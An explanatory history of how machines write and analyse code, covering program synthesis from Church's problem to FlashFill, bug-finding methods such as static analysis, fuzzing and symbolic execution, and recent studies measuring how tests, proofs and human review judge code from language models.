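# How AI learned to write and analyse code: from program synthesis and bug finding to large models in daily use

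## What writing and analysing code asks of a machine

A computer program is a list of instructions, in a formal language, that a computer carries out. Researchers have tried to automate both the writing and the analysis of programs. Producing a program automatically from a statement of what it should do is called program synthesis. Analysis means examining an existing program for places where it does something it should not. Some faults only crash the program or give wrong answers, but others are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to make software do something its owner did not allow. For decades, separate groups of researchers built tools for writing and for analysis, but large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, now do both.

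### One small function

Many programs need the midpoint of two whole numbers. One example is binary search, the standard way to find an entry in a sorted list, which looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. A specification, which states what a program should do, could require that for all whole numbers low and high with 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ 2³¹ − 1, the program return (low + high) / 2, rounded down. The upper limit, 2,147,483,647, is the largest value an ordinary 32-bit integer can hold in a language such as Java.

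The writing job looks trivial, and most programmers would give the same answer:

`mid = (low + high) / 2`

The analysis task is to find what is wrong with `(low + high) / 2`. As Bloch explained in *Extra, Extra* (2006), the sum can exceed the largest value the machine can hold and wrap round to a negative number. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 2,000,000,000, the midpoint is 1,750,000,000, but the machine computes −397,483,648, and a Java program that uses this as a position in a list stops with an error. Bloch had put this line into Java's standard library, where it sat for about nine years before it broke someone's program. One repair is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never produces an intermediate value larger than high, provided the inputs are not negative. The specification rules out negative inputs, but if it allowed them, the subtraction could overflow, for example with low at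 minus two billion and high at plus two billion.

Writing code means finding a program *p* that meets the specification on every input *x*. Analysis starts from a given *p* and looks for an input *x* on which the specification fails, or for a proof that no such input exists. A writer who wants to be certain that a program is correct therefore also has to analyse each candidate.

The specification may also restrict what the program looks like. The review article *Search-based Program Synthesis* gives a version of the midpoint task in which the program may not switch to 64-bit numbers to make room for the sum. One answer that few people would think of unprompted is `(x & y) + ((x ^ y) >> 1)`, which adds the binary digits that the two numbers share to half the value of those in which they differ.

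A loose specification causes a different problem, because wrong programs can satisfy it. Suppose the only instructions are two examples: 2 and 8 should give 5, and 0 and 10 should give 5. The faulty line satisfies both, and so does a function that always returns 5. Solar-Lezama (2018) calls this under-specification in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, and observes that choosing well among the programs that fit can decide whether a synthesis system is useful at all.

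### Proof, tests and human review

Programmers have three main ways to judge whether a program is right, and Bloch concluded from the midpoint fault that no single method is enough.

Tests are the easiest way to check code. A unit test runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. The faulty midpoint calculation passes a test that gives it 2 and 8 and expects 5. The specification allows about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ input pairs, and the calculation is wrong on roughly half of them, so a handful of random pairs from the full range would almost certainly have exposed the fault. But people chose test inputs based on what they considered a normal list, and inside a binary search the fault appears only with a list of about a billion entries, which Bloch describes as inconceivable in the 1980s.

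*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tests miss faults in realistic work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects, each with hidden tests that a repair must pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed on 85.0% of the tasks. An automated auditor then wrote further tests for each passing repair, and counted a test only if the model's repair failed it and the developers' own repair passed it. The pass rate fell to 58.2%, so almost a third of the repairs that had first passed now failed. Because the auditor used the developers' repair as the standard, part of that drop may reflect behaviour that the original report did not specify.

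Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, and these tests can reject a different but equally valid solution.

A proof covers every permitted input at once. The programmer attaches a formal specification to the code, and a program called a verifier checks by logic that the code must satisfy it. The specification or the assumptions may still be wrong. According to Bloch, Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* gave a binary search together with a proof and tests, yet the code contained the midpoint fault for two decades. The proof assumed that the midpoint line computes an average, which is true for whole numbers in mathematics but not always for 32-bit integers.

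The weak point of code from language models is usually the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran an existing method for producing verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 and a set of short programming exercises. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of these, 94.7% stated no condition on their output, and only 1.9% tied the proof to a separately defined specification. The method's instructions did not require one, so the error lies in reading "99.1% verified" as "99.1% correct". The paper also gives an example of a specification that is too weak. A function is meant to return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes.

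Ma and colleagues found the same bottleneck on their larger tasks. The model resolved about 85% of the problems without a formal specification and about 95% when given a correct one, but having it write its own brought no improvement. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote from the problem report alone passed an audit, and most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. People are also unlikely to supply the specifications. Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatic Programming* that software engineers are reluctant to write them and that large systems generally lack them.

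A proof also depends on the software underneath it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attack on a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. More than 105 million trial runs found no memory fault in the proved code, but they found one fault in a part that no proof covered and another in Lean's supporting code, an arithmetic overflow much like the one in the midpoint line. The checker itself can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a bogus proof of that theorem as checked, because of a bug that its developers have since fixed. But a repair to Lean helps everyone who uses it, whereas each new program needs its own specification.

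Human review catches problems that tests and proofs don't cover, such as working code that nobody will be able to maintain, but it is erratic. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines with a planted vulnerability. They then told those who had missed it that a vulnerability was there, and 60 people still could not find it. Participants did much better when the code showed a textbook attack pattern than when the flaw was an unchecked quantity that could be negative.

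METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares review with tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of open-source projects judge 296 code changes by AI models from 2024 and 2025, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure allows for the reviewers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had adopted. The models had no chance to respond to comments, which a human contributor normally would have.

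### Why both jobs are hard in general

The obvious way to write a program automatically is to try every candidate, shortest first, until one meets the specification, but the number of candidates grows rapidly with length. Expressions built from just four ingredients (low, high, 1 and 2) and four operations (+, −, × and /) show how rapidly. With *k* operations there are *C*ₖ × 4ᵏ × 4ᵏ⁺¹ of them, where *C*ₖ counts the ways to place the brackets. The faulty midpoint line uses two operations and is one of 2,048 expressions. The repaired line uses three and is one of 81,920. At ten operations, fewer than some real programs have on a single line, the count is about 7 × 10¹⁶, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need more than two years. Each added operation multiplies the work by a factor that starts at 16 and climbs towards 64, so a faster computer can search only slightly longer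 expressions in the same time.

Analysis faces a harder limit. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others don't. Rice's proof does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, a simple scan can tell whether a program contains a division sign.

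The midpoint function shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a checker could decide, for any function, whether it computes midpoints correctly. For any program *P*, we could build a function that runs *P*, ignores the result, and then returns the right midpoint. If *P* eventually stops, the new function is correct. If *P* runs forever, the function never returns anything, so it is incorrect. The checker would therefore reveal whether *P* stops. But no algorithm can do that for every program, because a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own text and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The same argument works for the other properties the theorem covers.

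The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to check individual programs. Rice remarks in the same paper that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". The midpoint line is such a case. It always stops and has a finite number of inputs, so a computer could in principle check them all, though at a billion a second that would take over seventy years. A solver that treats 32-bit arithmetic as logic can instead look directly for two numbers whose sum is too large.

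Narrow properties of important code can often be proved as well. In August 2026 Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in such proofs, announced one about Binder, a driver in the Android operating system that handles untrusted data on three billion devices. It proved that the code that decodes incoming data never panics, or aborts with an error, whatever bytes another program sends. This does not guarantee that the code decodes those bytes correctly.

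Other tools trade some accuracy for generality. Static analysis looks for faults in a program's text without running it. Rice's theorem implies that a tool of this kind must sometimes miss a fault, report one that isn't there (a false positive), or give no answer. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. A crash is solid evidence of a fault, but the program may still have faults if no crash occurs.

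The usual way to make writing code tractable is to shrink the space of candidate programs. A small language with a few text operations is enough to reformat a column of names in a spreadsheet, and a search through such a language can finish quickly. *Search-based Program Synthesis* cites logical constraint solving as a reason for optimism, since it is also intractable in general, yet years of engineering produced tools that work well on many practical problems.

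### Language models and how to score them

Machine learning can also narrow the search, by learning from existing code which programs are likely. Solar-Lezama describes the standard problem of machine learning as finding a function whose behaviour closely matches a set of data. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of text or code. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of values, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. To write a program, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of length ten, and a good model puts most of the probability on very few of them. But likely code is not always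 correct, and a model can reproduce a common fault as readily as a common solution.

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict tokens across a huge body of text and code. Lyu and colleagues stress the practical advantage of not having to label the data by hand. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as programming requests paired with good solutions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text.

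In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. For code, the score can come from running tests, in which case training does not penalise errors that the tests miss. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as an editor and a command line, so it can run its code, read the errors and try again.

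A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For writing code, the score is typically the share of tasks on which the program passes its tests, or a variant such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes. Some newer measurements instead report a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A benchmark becomes misleading if its problems or answers were in the training data (contamination), and it stops being useful for comparing the best systems once their scores are too high to distinguish them (saturation).

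Analysis needs different scores, because most code is not faulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 functions contain a vulnerability, and a tool flags 80 functions, 40 of them rightly. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is 40/80, or 50%. Its recall, the share of the real faults that it finds, is 40/50, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3 ≈ 0.62.

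F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. Accuracy would be useless here because the tool classifies 950 of the 1,000 functions correctly, and so would a tool that never raised an alarm.

Precision also depends on how common faults are in the code under test. If only 5 of the 1,000 functions were vulnerable, and the tool still caught the same share of them and wrongly flagged the same share of sound functions, it would raise about 46 alarms. Only 4 would be real, so its precision would drop from 50% to about 9%. A detector that performs well on a benchmark where half the samples are faulty can therefore be close to unusable on ordinary software.

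## Programs derived from logic and from examples, 1957 to 2015

At a summer institute in 1957, the logician Alonzo Church gave the first exact statement of the program-writing problem, but for circuits. He asked for a method that would take a requirement stated in logic and either construct a circuit that meets it or determine that no such circuit exists. Later researchers wanted to generate ordinary programs, some from logical specifications and others from examples. They had no large collections of code to learn from, so their systems had to find each program by proof or by search.

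### Church's problem

Church's circuit runs forever, and at each tick it receives one input bit and must produce one output bit before the next input arrives. The requirement therefore relates two infinite sequences. *Constructing Winning Strategies in Infinite Games* (Thomas, 2007) gives an example with three conditions. Whenever the input is 1, the output must be 1. The output must never be 0 twice in a row. If the input is 0 infinitely often, the output must be 0 infinitely often. A circuit with one bit of memory can meet all three conditions by outputting 1 when the input is 1, and the opposite of its own last output when the input is 0.

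Some requirements are impossible for any circuit to meet, even though every input sequence has a suitable output sequence. Suppose each output bit must equal the next input bit. The right output is the input shifted by one place, but a circuit would have to guess each bit before it arrives, and someone who controls the input can always send the opposite bit.

Büchi and Landweber (1967), in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies*, treated the requirement as a game in which one player picks the input bits and the other picks the output bits. The output player wins if the two sequences satisfy the requirement. Their algorithm translates the requirement into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, which follows both sequences. It then works out which player can force a win. If the output player can, the winning strategy is the circuit, and it needs only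 a fixed amount of memory. Trying circuits one after another would also find a solution if one exists, but would run forever if none does, whereas this algorithm always stops with an answer.

The solution covers a logic that can express the order of moments in time but not addition, and Thomas notes that the corresponding theorem fails once the logic includes addition. The solution can also require an enormous amount of memory. For one game with *n* letters, the construction that Thomas presents uses *n*! × *n* memory states, or about 36 million for ten letters. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) points out that Church never restricted the question to circuits with finite memory, and that researchers narrowed it after Büchi and Landweber's success. A circuit with finite memory can't even repeat every input bit twice, because the output falls further and further behind the input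 and the circuit has to store all the bits it has not yet output.

Researchers continued this line of work for circuits and controllers, and in 2014 the first competition compared their tools on roughly 500 benchmark problems. Unlike circuits and controllers, most software takes an input, computes something and stops.

### Programs from proofs

The specification of a program that stops can take the form "for every input *x* there is an output *y* that has the required relation to *x*". A proof of that statement may also show how to find *y*. Deductive synthesis extracts that method and turns it into a program.

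The maximum of two whole numbers *a* and *b* is about the smallest interesting case. The specification says that for all *a* and *b* there is a *y* with *y* ≥ *a*, *y* ≥ *b*, and either *y* = *a* or *y* = *b*. (Without the last condition, any sufficiently large number would do.) The proof has two cases. If *a* < *b*, choose *y* = *b*, which is at least as large as both numbers and equal to one of them. Otherwise *a* is at least as large as *b*, so choose *y* = *a*. Putting the two choices together gives the program:

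`if a < b then b else a`

To prove that a suitable *y* exists, a theorem prover usually assumes that none does and looks for a contradiction. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, added a term to that assumption to record what the prover substitutes for *y*. When the prover finds a contradiction, this term contains the answer. If the proof splits into cases, the answer can be an if-then-else expression.

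Green's system, QA3, used this method to write a program in LISP, a language built around lists, that puts two numbers in order. Sorting a whole list was much harder. Green found a correct proof by hand, but QA3 did not find the program in a reasonable time until the axioms were changed. Even then, much of the design came from Green, who had divided the job into sorting and merging, described the merging function, and supplied the assumption that the program already works on the rest of the list.

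Waldinger and Lee (1969) separated the proof from the programming language in *PROW*. Their system first established the algorithm and then translated it into LISP, so a user could switch languages by replacing the translator. They wrote that its programs were free of logical errors and needed no debugging. As with any proof, this assumes that the specification and axioms are right.

Loops and recursion, where a function calls itself, require mathematical induction, and early provers handled it badly. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, a report that became a journal article in 1980, built induction into the rules. Their main example is whole-number division. Given *i* ≥ 0 and *j* > 0, the task is to find a quotient *y* such that, for some remainder *z*,

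*i* = *y* × *j* + *z*, with 0 ≤ *z* < *j*.

The first value to try for *y* is 0. The equation then makes *z* equal to *i*, and the conditions hold exactly when *i* < *j*, so 0 is the right answer in that case.

For the remaining case, write *y* as *y*′ + 1 and move one *j* to the left-hand side, which gives *i* − *j* = *y*′ × *j* + *z*. This is the original problem with *i* − *j* in place of *i*. Induction allows the proof to assume that the program already works for smaller inputs, and *i* − *j* is smaller than *i* because *j* is positive. Hence *y*′ is `div(i - j, j)`, and the answer is one more than that. The two cases combine into:

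`div(i, j) = if i < j then 0 else div(i - j, j) + 1`

For 17 divided by 5, the program subtracts 5 three times, leaving 2, and returns 3. If the record follows *z* instead of *y*, the same proof produces a program that computes the remainder.

Someone still had to decide what to try next at every step. Manna and Waldinger set aside the question of how to choose, and said their system had not been implemented. Their rules guarantee that a finished derivation is correct, but a prover that applies them without a strategy also generates a great many true but useless statements.

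An early proposal from the research institute SRI, *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, described the program-writing performance of existing theorem-proving systems as "unimpressive when compared with that of a human being". It attributed this to weak provers and the unnatural language in which users had to state their problems. One response was to supply more knowledge by hand. *Synthesis* describes DEDALUS, a system that transformed specifications into programs using more than a hundred rules, with each rule written as a small program.

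Provers have since become far stronger. In *Program Synthesis in Saturation*, Hozzová, Kovács and colleagues (2024) used a descendant of Green's method that took 0.03 seconds to produce a program for finding the larger of two numbers. Finding the largest of 20 numbers took 13 seconds to solve, 22 took 55 and 23 took 215, while 24 could not be solved within the five-minute limit. The method produces only programs without recursion, so each extra number makes the program longer and the search harder, whereas a programmer would write a loop that handles a list of any length.

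### Programs from examples

Examples are much easier to supply than axioms. *Inferring LISP Programs from Examples* (Shaw et al., 1975) described a system that could infer some recursive programs from a single input and its output. Two years later Phillip Summers made the approach more rigorous with THESYS, a system that looked for a regular pattern in how successive outputs were built.

Take a function that should return the last element of a list, with three examples: (A) gives A, (A B) gives B, and (A B C) gives C. In LISP one can take the first element of a list, or the rest of the list without it. Each output therefore has a recipe:

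- for one element, `first(x)`
- for two, `first(rest(x))`
- for three, `first(rest(rest(x)))`

Each recipe is the previous one with `rest(x)` in place of `x`. If that pattern continues, the function must return `first(x)` when nothing follows the first element, and otherwise call itself on `rest(x)`. The resulting program handles lists of any length, and finding it takes little search.

Three examples don't determine the correct output for a list of four items. Summers could prove that a program follows from a pattern in the examples, but not that the user had that pattern in mind. The approach also works only when an output's structure shows how to compute it, as with a list of letters but not with a "yes" to whether a number is prime.

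Genetic programming, which John Koza set out in a 1992 book, does not use such analysis. It begins with a population of random programs, runs each one on a set of inputs, and scores how close its outputs are to the correct ones. Programs with better scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. The main way to combine two parents is to swap parts of their expressions. For example, swapping the second operands of `x + x` and `x * 3` gives `x + 3` and `x * x`. Occasional random changes, called mutations, can add variety.

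One of Koza's standard exercises was to recover the formula *x*⁴ + *x*³ + *x*² + *x* from its values at 20 points. With a population of 500 programs and at most 51 generations, a run produced no more than 25,500 programs, a tiny share of the possible expressions. The method can succeed with so few because a partial formula such as *x*⁴ + *x*³ is already fairly close, and selection can build on it.

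Genetic programming needs only a way to score programs, not axioms or a proof, so it is widely applicable. But for much code, the score does not rise steadily as a program gets closer to correct. A sorting program with one comparison the wrong way round may fail nearly every test, so its score does not show that it is one symbol from correct. Evolved programs also often grow long and hard to read, which makes it difficult for a person to check what they do on inputs not used in scoring.

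### Sketches and counterexamples

Another way to shrink the search is to let the programmer write the easy part. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) introduced Sketch, a language in which the programmer writes an outline and puts `??` wherever a constant is hard to work out. The programmer also supplies a specification, usually a simple, slow program that gives the right answers.

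One of their examples finds the rightmost 0 in a binary number, so that 10100111 should give 00001000. The specification goes through the digits one at a time. For the fast version, the programmer remembers that the trick involves adding something, inverting the digits and combining the results, and writes:

`~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`

Sketch fills the holes with 0 and 1, which gives `~x & (x + 1)`. In *Constraint-based Search I*, Samanta compares the method to curve fitting, with the programmer choosing the family of curves and the solver finding the parameters.

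The difficulty is that the constants have to work for every input. If *c* stands for the unknown constants, *P* for the specification and *S* for the sketch, the task is to find a *c* such that, for all *x*,

*P*(*x*) = *S*(*x*, *c*).

Counterexample-guided synthesis splits this into two easier questions and alternates between them. A synthesiser searches for a *c* that works on the few inputs collected so far. A checker then searches for any input on which that *c* fails. If it finds one, that input is added to the collection and the synthesiser searches again. If there is none, *c* is the answer.

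Suppose the specification is `x + x`, the sketch is `x * ??`, and *x* is an 8-bit number from 0 to 255, with larger results wrapping round to 0. If the first input is *x* = 0, any constant *c* in place of `??` gives the right result, so the synthesiser may propose *c* = 0. The checker looks for an input on which the program and the specification differ, and returns *x* = 1, where the program gives 0 and the specification gives 2. Now *c* must also satisfy 1 × *c* = 2, so *c* must be 2. The checker finds no input on which that fails, and the run ends after the synthesiser has used two of the 256 possible inputs.

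The choice of counterexample can affect the number of rounds. If the checker had returned *x* = 2, the condition would have been 2 × *c* = 4, which *c* = 130 also satisfies, since 260 wraps round to 4. This constant works for every even *x* and fails for every odd one, so the checker would have returned an odd number and forced a third round. The loop still ends, because each counterexample is new and the number of inputs is finite.

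In practice the loop ends surprisingly early. Solar-Lezama and colleagues tested Sketch on one round of AES, the standard encryption method. Their sketch left a 32,768-bit table blank, so the number of possible tables has nearly 10,000 digits. The loop needed 655 inputs and about an hour to fill it in. The resulting code ran within 10% of the speed of a hand-tuned version and more than 900 times as fast as the specification.

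The table was a favourable case because its entries are largely independent of one another. Counting the 1s in a binary number was less favourable. The solver took 0.08 seconds to find the constants for 4-bit numbers, 1.1 seconds for 8-bit numbers and about 17 minutes for 16-bit numbers. In separate runs on the 16-bit task, Solar-Lezama and colleagues cut the time from 1,594 seconds to 22 by specifying that the first shift moves the digits by one place and that each later shift is a multiple of the one before. In one run, the solver produced a program that shifts by 1, 2, 8 and 4 places instead of the textbook 1, 2, 4 and 8, and is just as correct and efficient.

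Sketch gives a definite answer only because it handles programs that have bounded inputs and always stop, to which Rice's theorem does not apply. Its guarantee therefore covers only inputs within those bounds. The system could complete a sketch of Karatsuba's method, a fast way to multiply large numbers, and verify it for 12-bit numbers. The completed program works for numbers of any size, but the programmer had to establish that separately.

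Counterexample-guided search soon spread beyond Sketch, and by 2013 there were enough rival solvers to need a common format. Rajeev Alur and colleagues proposed one, syntax-guided synthesis, in which each problem consists of a logical specification and a grammar that defines the search space by listing the expressions a program may use. For a program that returns the larger of two numbers, the grammar might allow the two inputs, addition, comparison and if-then-else. If it allowed only sums of inputs and constants, no program could satisfy the specification.

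Annual competitions began in 2014, in which solvers ran on the same problems under the same time limits. The results showed progress, particularly on short programs that manipulate binary digits. By 2019, according to Solar-Lezama, the winner solved every such problem the organisers set. The competitions measured how fast solvers could find a program once someone had stated the problem precisely, which most programmers never did.

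### The cost of a specification

Green held that it is often much easier to state a test for a correct answer than to construct the answer. Sorting supports that view up to a point, since the specification "the same elements, in increasing order" is shorter than any sorting program.

But Green's formal version requires only that every element of one list appear in the other. For the list (2 2), a program that returns (2) would pass, so Green had to restrict the task to lists without repeated numbers. The prover also needed ten axioms about LISP, as well as axioms for every notion in the specification. Together these were much longer than the sorting program itself, and few people outside research would have written them to avoid writing a short function.

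Sketch replaced the axioms with a program, which is more natural for programmers to write. This helps only when a simple, correct version is available and the hard part is making it fast. Encryption is ideal because a standard defines exactly what the output must be. Payroll systems and websites have no such standard, and deciding what they should do is a large part of the work.

The search was the other obstacle. Solar-Lezama writes that the techniques of this period could synthesise only fairly small programs, though some of these were intricate algorithms, and could not use natural language. Most software development also consists of fixing faults in existing systems or adding features to them, whereas a typical synthesiser needed a clean specification of a self-contained function. Dividing a large system into such functions and specifying each one was already much of the work of programming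 it.

### FlashFill

The first commercial application, by Solar-Lezama's account, was FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since the 2013 version. It grew out of a method that the Microsoft researcher Sumit Gulwani published in 2011, and it served people who may not have thought of their task as programming. A user with a column of full names types "Hopper, G." beside "Grace Hopper", and the software works out a small program to fill in the other rows.

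The programs are written in a language designed for this job. Each one joins pieces of text that are either fixed or copied from the input. A program can locate the start and end of a copied piece by counting characters or by matching a pattern, such as the beginning of the last word.

Even so, a very large number of programs fit one example. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to cut the ten characters of "Hopper, G." into consecutive pieces, and most pieces have several possible origins. "Hopper" could be fixed text, characters 7 to 12 of the input, or the last word. Gulwani's algorithm stores the possible origins of each of the output's 55 possible pieces once, rather than listing every combination. Any chain of pieces that spells out the whole output is a program.

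A second example, "Lovelace, A." for "Ada Lovelace", rules out both the fixed text and characters 7 to 12. The surname could still be either the last word or everything after the first space. These two rules give the same result for every two-word name, but for "Mary Ann Evans" the first gives "Evans, M." and the second gives "Ann Evans, M." Both fit the examples, so the software ranks the programs that fit and uses the one it scores as most plausible. Later researchers trained neural networks to find programs in languages of this kind.

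FlashFill avoided the two obstacles that had kept earlier systems in the laboratory. Its programs are short, so the search takes only a moment, and users specify them by typing examples of the result they want. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh report in *Program Synthesis* that several other mass-market products adopted programming by example within a decade. The method does not prove that the program does what the user meant. Someone with fifty names can check the column and correct an error such as "Ann Evans, M.", which gives FlashFill another example, but someone with fifty thousand names may never see the wrong row.

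## Automatic bug finding before machine learning, 1976 to 2016

The effort of writing specifications held back program synthesis, but a bug finder can often work without them. Some behaviour, such as crashing, looping forever or writing past the end of a block of memory, is wrong in almost any program, so a tool can look for it without a description of what the program is for. The main methods were static analysis, fuzzing and symbolic execution, and by 2016 all three had found serious faults in software in everyday use.

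### Static analysis

The simplest static checkers compare a program's text with a list of suspicious patterns. Lint, which Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs in the 1970s, warned C programmers about problems such as unused variables. Later checkers also followed the paths through a function. For example, they could check that a program releases every lock it acquires. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, and failing to release one can freeze the system. The checker finds each call to `lock()`, follows every path from there to the end of the function, and gives a warning if a path has no `unlock()`. It never runs the code, so it can check software for a device the tester doesn't own.

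Someone still had to supply the rules for bug-finding tools to check. Linux had millions of lines of code by hundreds or thousands of developers, who had written down few of their conventions. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues therefore inferred the rules from the code itself.

One of their methods looks for contradictions in code. A Linux driver tested whether `card`, a memory address, was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing. If it was, the driver tried to print an error message that included a number stored at that address, which crashed the system. Reading the number makes sense only if `card` isn't null, which contradicts the result of the test. A checker can flag this conflict without determining whether the test or the message is wrong.

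The other method is statistical. If a call to one function is nearly always followed by a call to another, the pairing is probably a rule and the exceptions are probably bugs. Engler and colleagues scored each candidate rule with

*z* = (*e*/*n* − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of places where the rule could apply and *e* is the number where the code follows it. A rule that holds in 9 cases out of 10 scores 0, one that holds in 99 out of 100 scores 3, and one that holds in 999 out of 1,000 scores about 10.4. Each has a single exception, but the last exception is much the most suspicious. The researchers read the alarms from the top of the ranking and stopped when too many were false.

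One checker looked for code that used a function's result without testing whether the function had failed. It found 195 bugs in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems, with 37 false positives. For 116 of the bugs, the researchers had not known beforehand that the function could fail, so a checker using rules they had written by hand would have missed them. The implied precision of 84% overstates the checker's accuracy, because the researchers rarely inspected the lower-ranked alarms.

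The method depends on programmers being right most of the time. It misses a rule that nearly everyone breaks, and the statistical version also misses rules that apply in only a few places.

### False alarms in commercial use

Engler's group began selling a version of its tool in 2002 through a company called Coverity. By the end of 2009 about 700 customers had licensed it, according to the team's own account, *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010). The tool skipped code it could not handle, which helped it get through millions of lines overnight. It was not designed to prove that a program was free of faults.

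Coverity found that customers began to ignore the tool once more than about 30% of its alarms were false. It aimed to keep false alarms below 20% in its established checkers, and usually chose to miss real bugs rather than raise more false alarms. The researchers had tolerated more. When Engler and colleagues searched Linux for unsafe uses of addresses supplied by users, 16 of the 28 alarms were false, and they would have accepted a much higher rate because the real bugs were security holes.

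Some of the alarms that users called false were real errors, because users tended to reject any report they didn't understand. One programmer insisted, wrongly, that the C standard allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. For years Coverity left out its checks for concurrency errors, which depend on the timing of parts of a program that run at once, because these errors were hard to explain to many users, though not too difficult to find. At one company, which had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors, the manager in charge was furious when a new version of the tool with better analysis raised the count to 3,600.

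Very simple checks were sometimes the most valuable. A Coverity engineer wrote one as an exercise, and it found a missing pair of brackets in the X Window System, the standard graphics software on Unix. The code contained `geteuid == 0` instead of `geteuid() == 0`, so it tested the function's location in memory rather than the value it returned. The mistake let any user of the machine take full control of it.

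### Fuzzing

Fuzzing grew out of a problem Barton Miller had while using a Unix computer from home during a storm. Noise on the telephone line put stray characters into his commands. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed standard programs. He put the problem on a list of projects for a University of Wisconsin class in autumn 1988.

For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), Miller, Fredriksen and So fed streams of up to 100,000 random characters to 88 programs, including editors and compilers. On the six versions of Unix that they tested broadly, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. The lowest figure came from a commercially tested IBM product, so conventional testing had missed many of these faults.

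A common cause of the crashes was code that copied input into a fixed space without checking its length. One program set aside 50 characters for a word but accepted words of any length. The Internet worm of 1988 had spread partly through a mistake of this kind, so some of the crashes pointed to possible security holes. In *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the study and found that every system they could compare had become more reliable, but that failure rates were still significant.

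The original tests counted any run that ended normally as a success, whatever the program had printed. Random input also rarely reaches code deep inside a program. Software that reads images, for example, rejects almost every random file at the first few bytes.

Coverage-guided fuzzing makes it easier to get past such checks. The best-known tool is American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. It adds small markers to the program that record which branches each run takes. According to AFL's *The afl-fuzz approach*, the tool starts with a queue of sample files, takes one, trims it and makes many altered copies. If a copy sends the program down a new branch, AFL adds it to the queue for further changes. This resembles genetic programming, but AFL evolves inputs and rewards them for reaching new code.

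A small program in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (2008) shows how much this can help. It reads four characters and crashes if at least three match the word "bad!" in the right positions. Four random bytes crash it about once in 4.2 million tries. But the program tests each character separately, so the first input with one correct character takes a new branch, and a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps that input. If the fuzzer changes one random byte at a time and always builds on its best input so far, it needs about 1,100 tries on average.

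That advantage disappears if the program makes a single all-or-nothing test:

`if (3*x + 1 == 100) crash();`

If *x* is a 32-bit number, only *x* = 33 causes the crash, and a random input hits it about once in 4.3 billion tries. Coverage does not help, because 32 takes the same branch as two billion, so coverage does not show that 32 is closer. A fuzzer that tried small numbers first would find 33 quickly, but not if the program instead compared the result with 1,500,000,001, because *x* would then have to be 500,000,000.

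### Symbolic execution

*Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) described how to run a program on symbols that stand for arbitrary inputs. Symbolic execution extracts equations from the program, such as 3*x* + 1 = 100. A constraint solver can solve this one almost instantly.

If the input *x* is the symbol α, the program computes 3*x* + 1 as the formula 3α + 1. Both outcomes of the test are possible, so the run splits into two branches, one with the condition 3α + 1 = 100 and the other with 3α + 1 ≠ 100. Later tests add more conditions, and all the conditions along one route through the program form its path condition. If a route reaches a fault, the solver looks for a value that satisfies the route's path condition, here α = 33. The tester can then run the program normally with that input and watch it crash, whereas someone still has to judge whether a static checker's alarm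 is a real bug.

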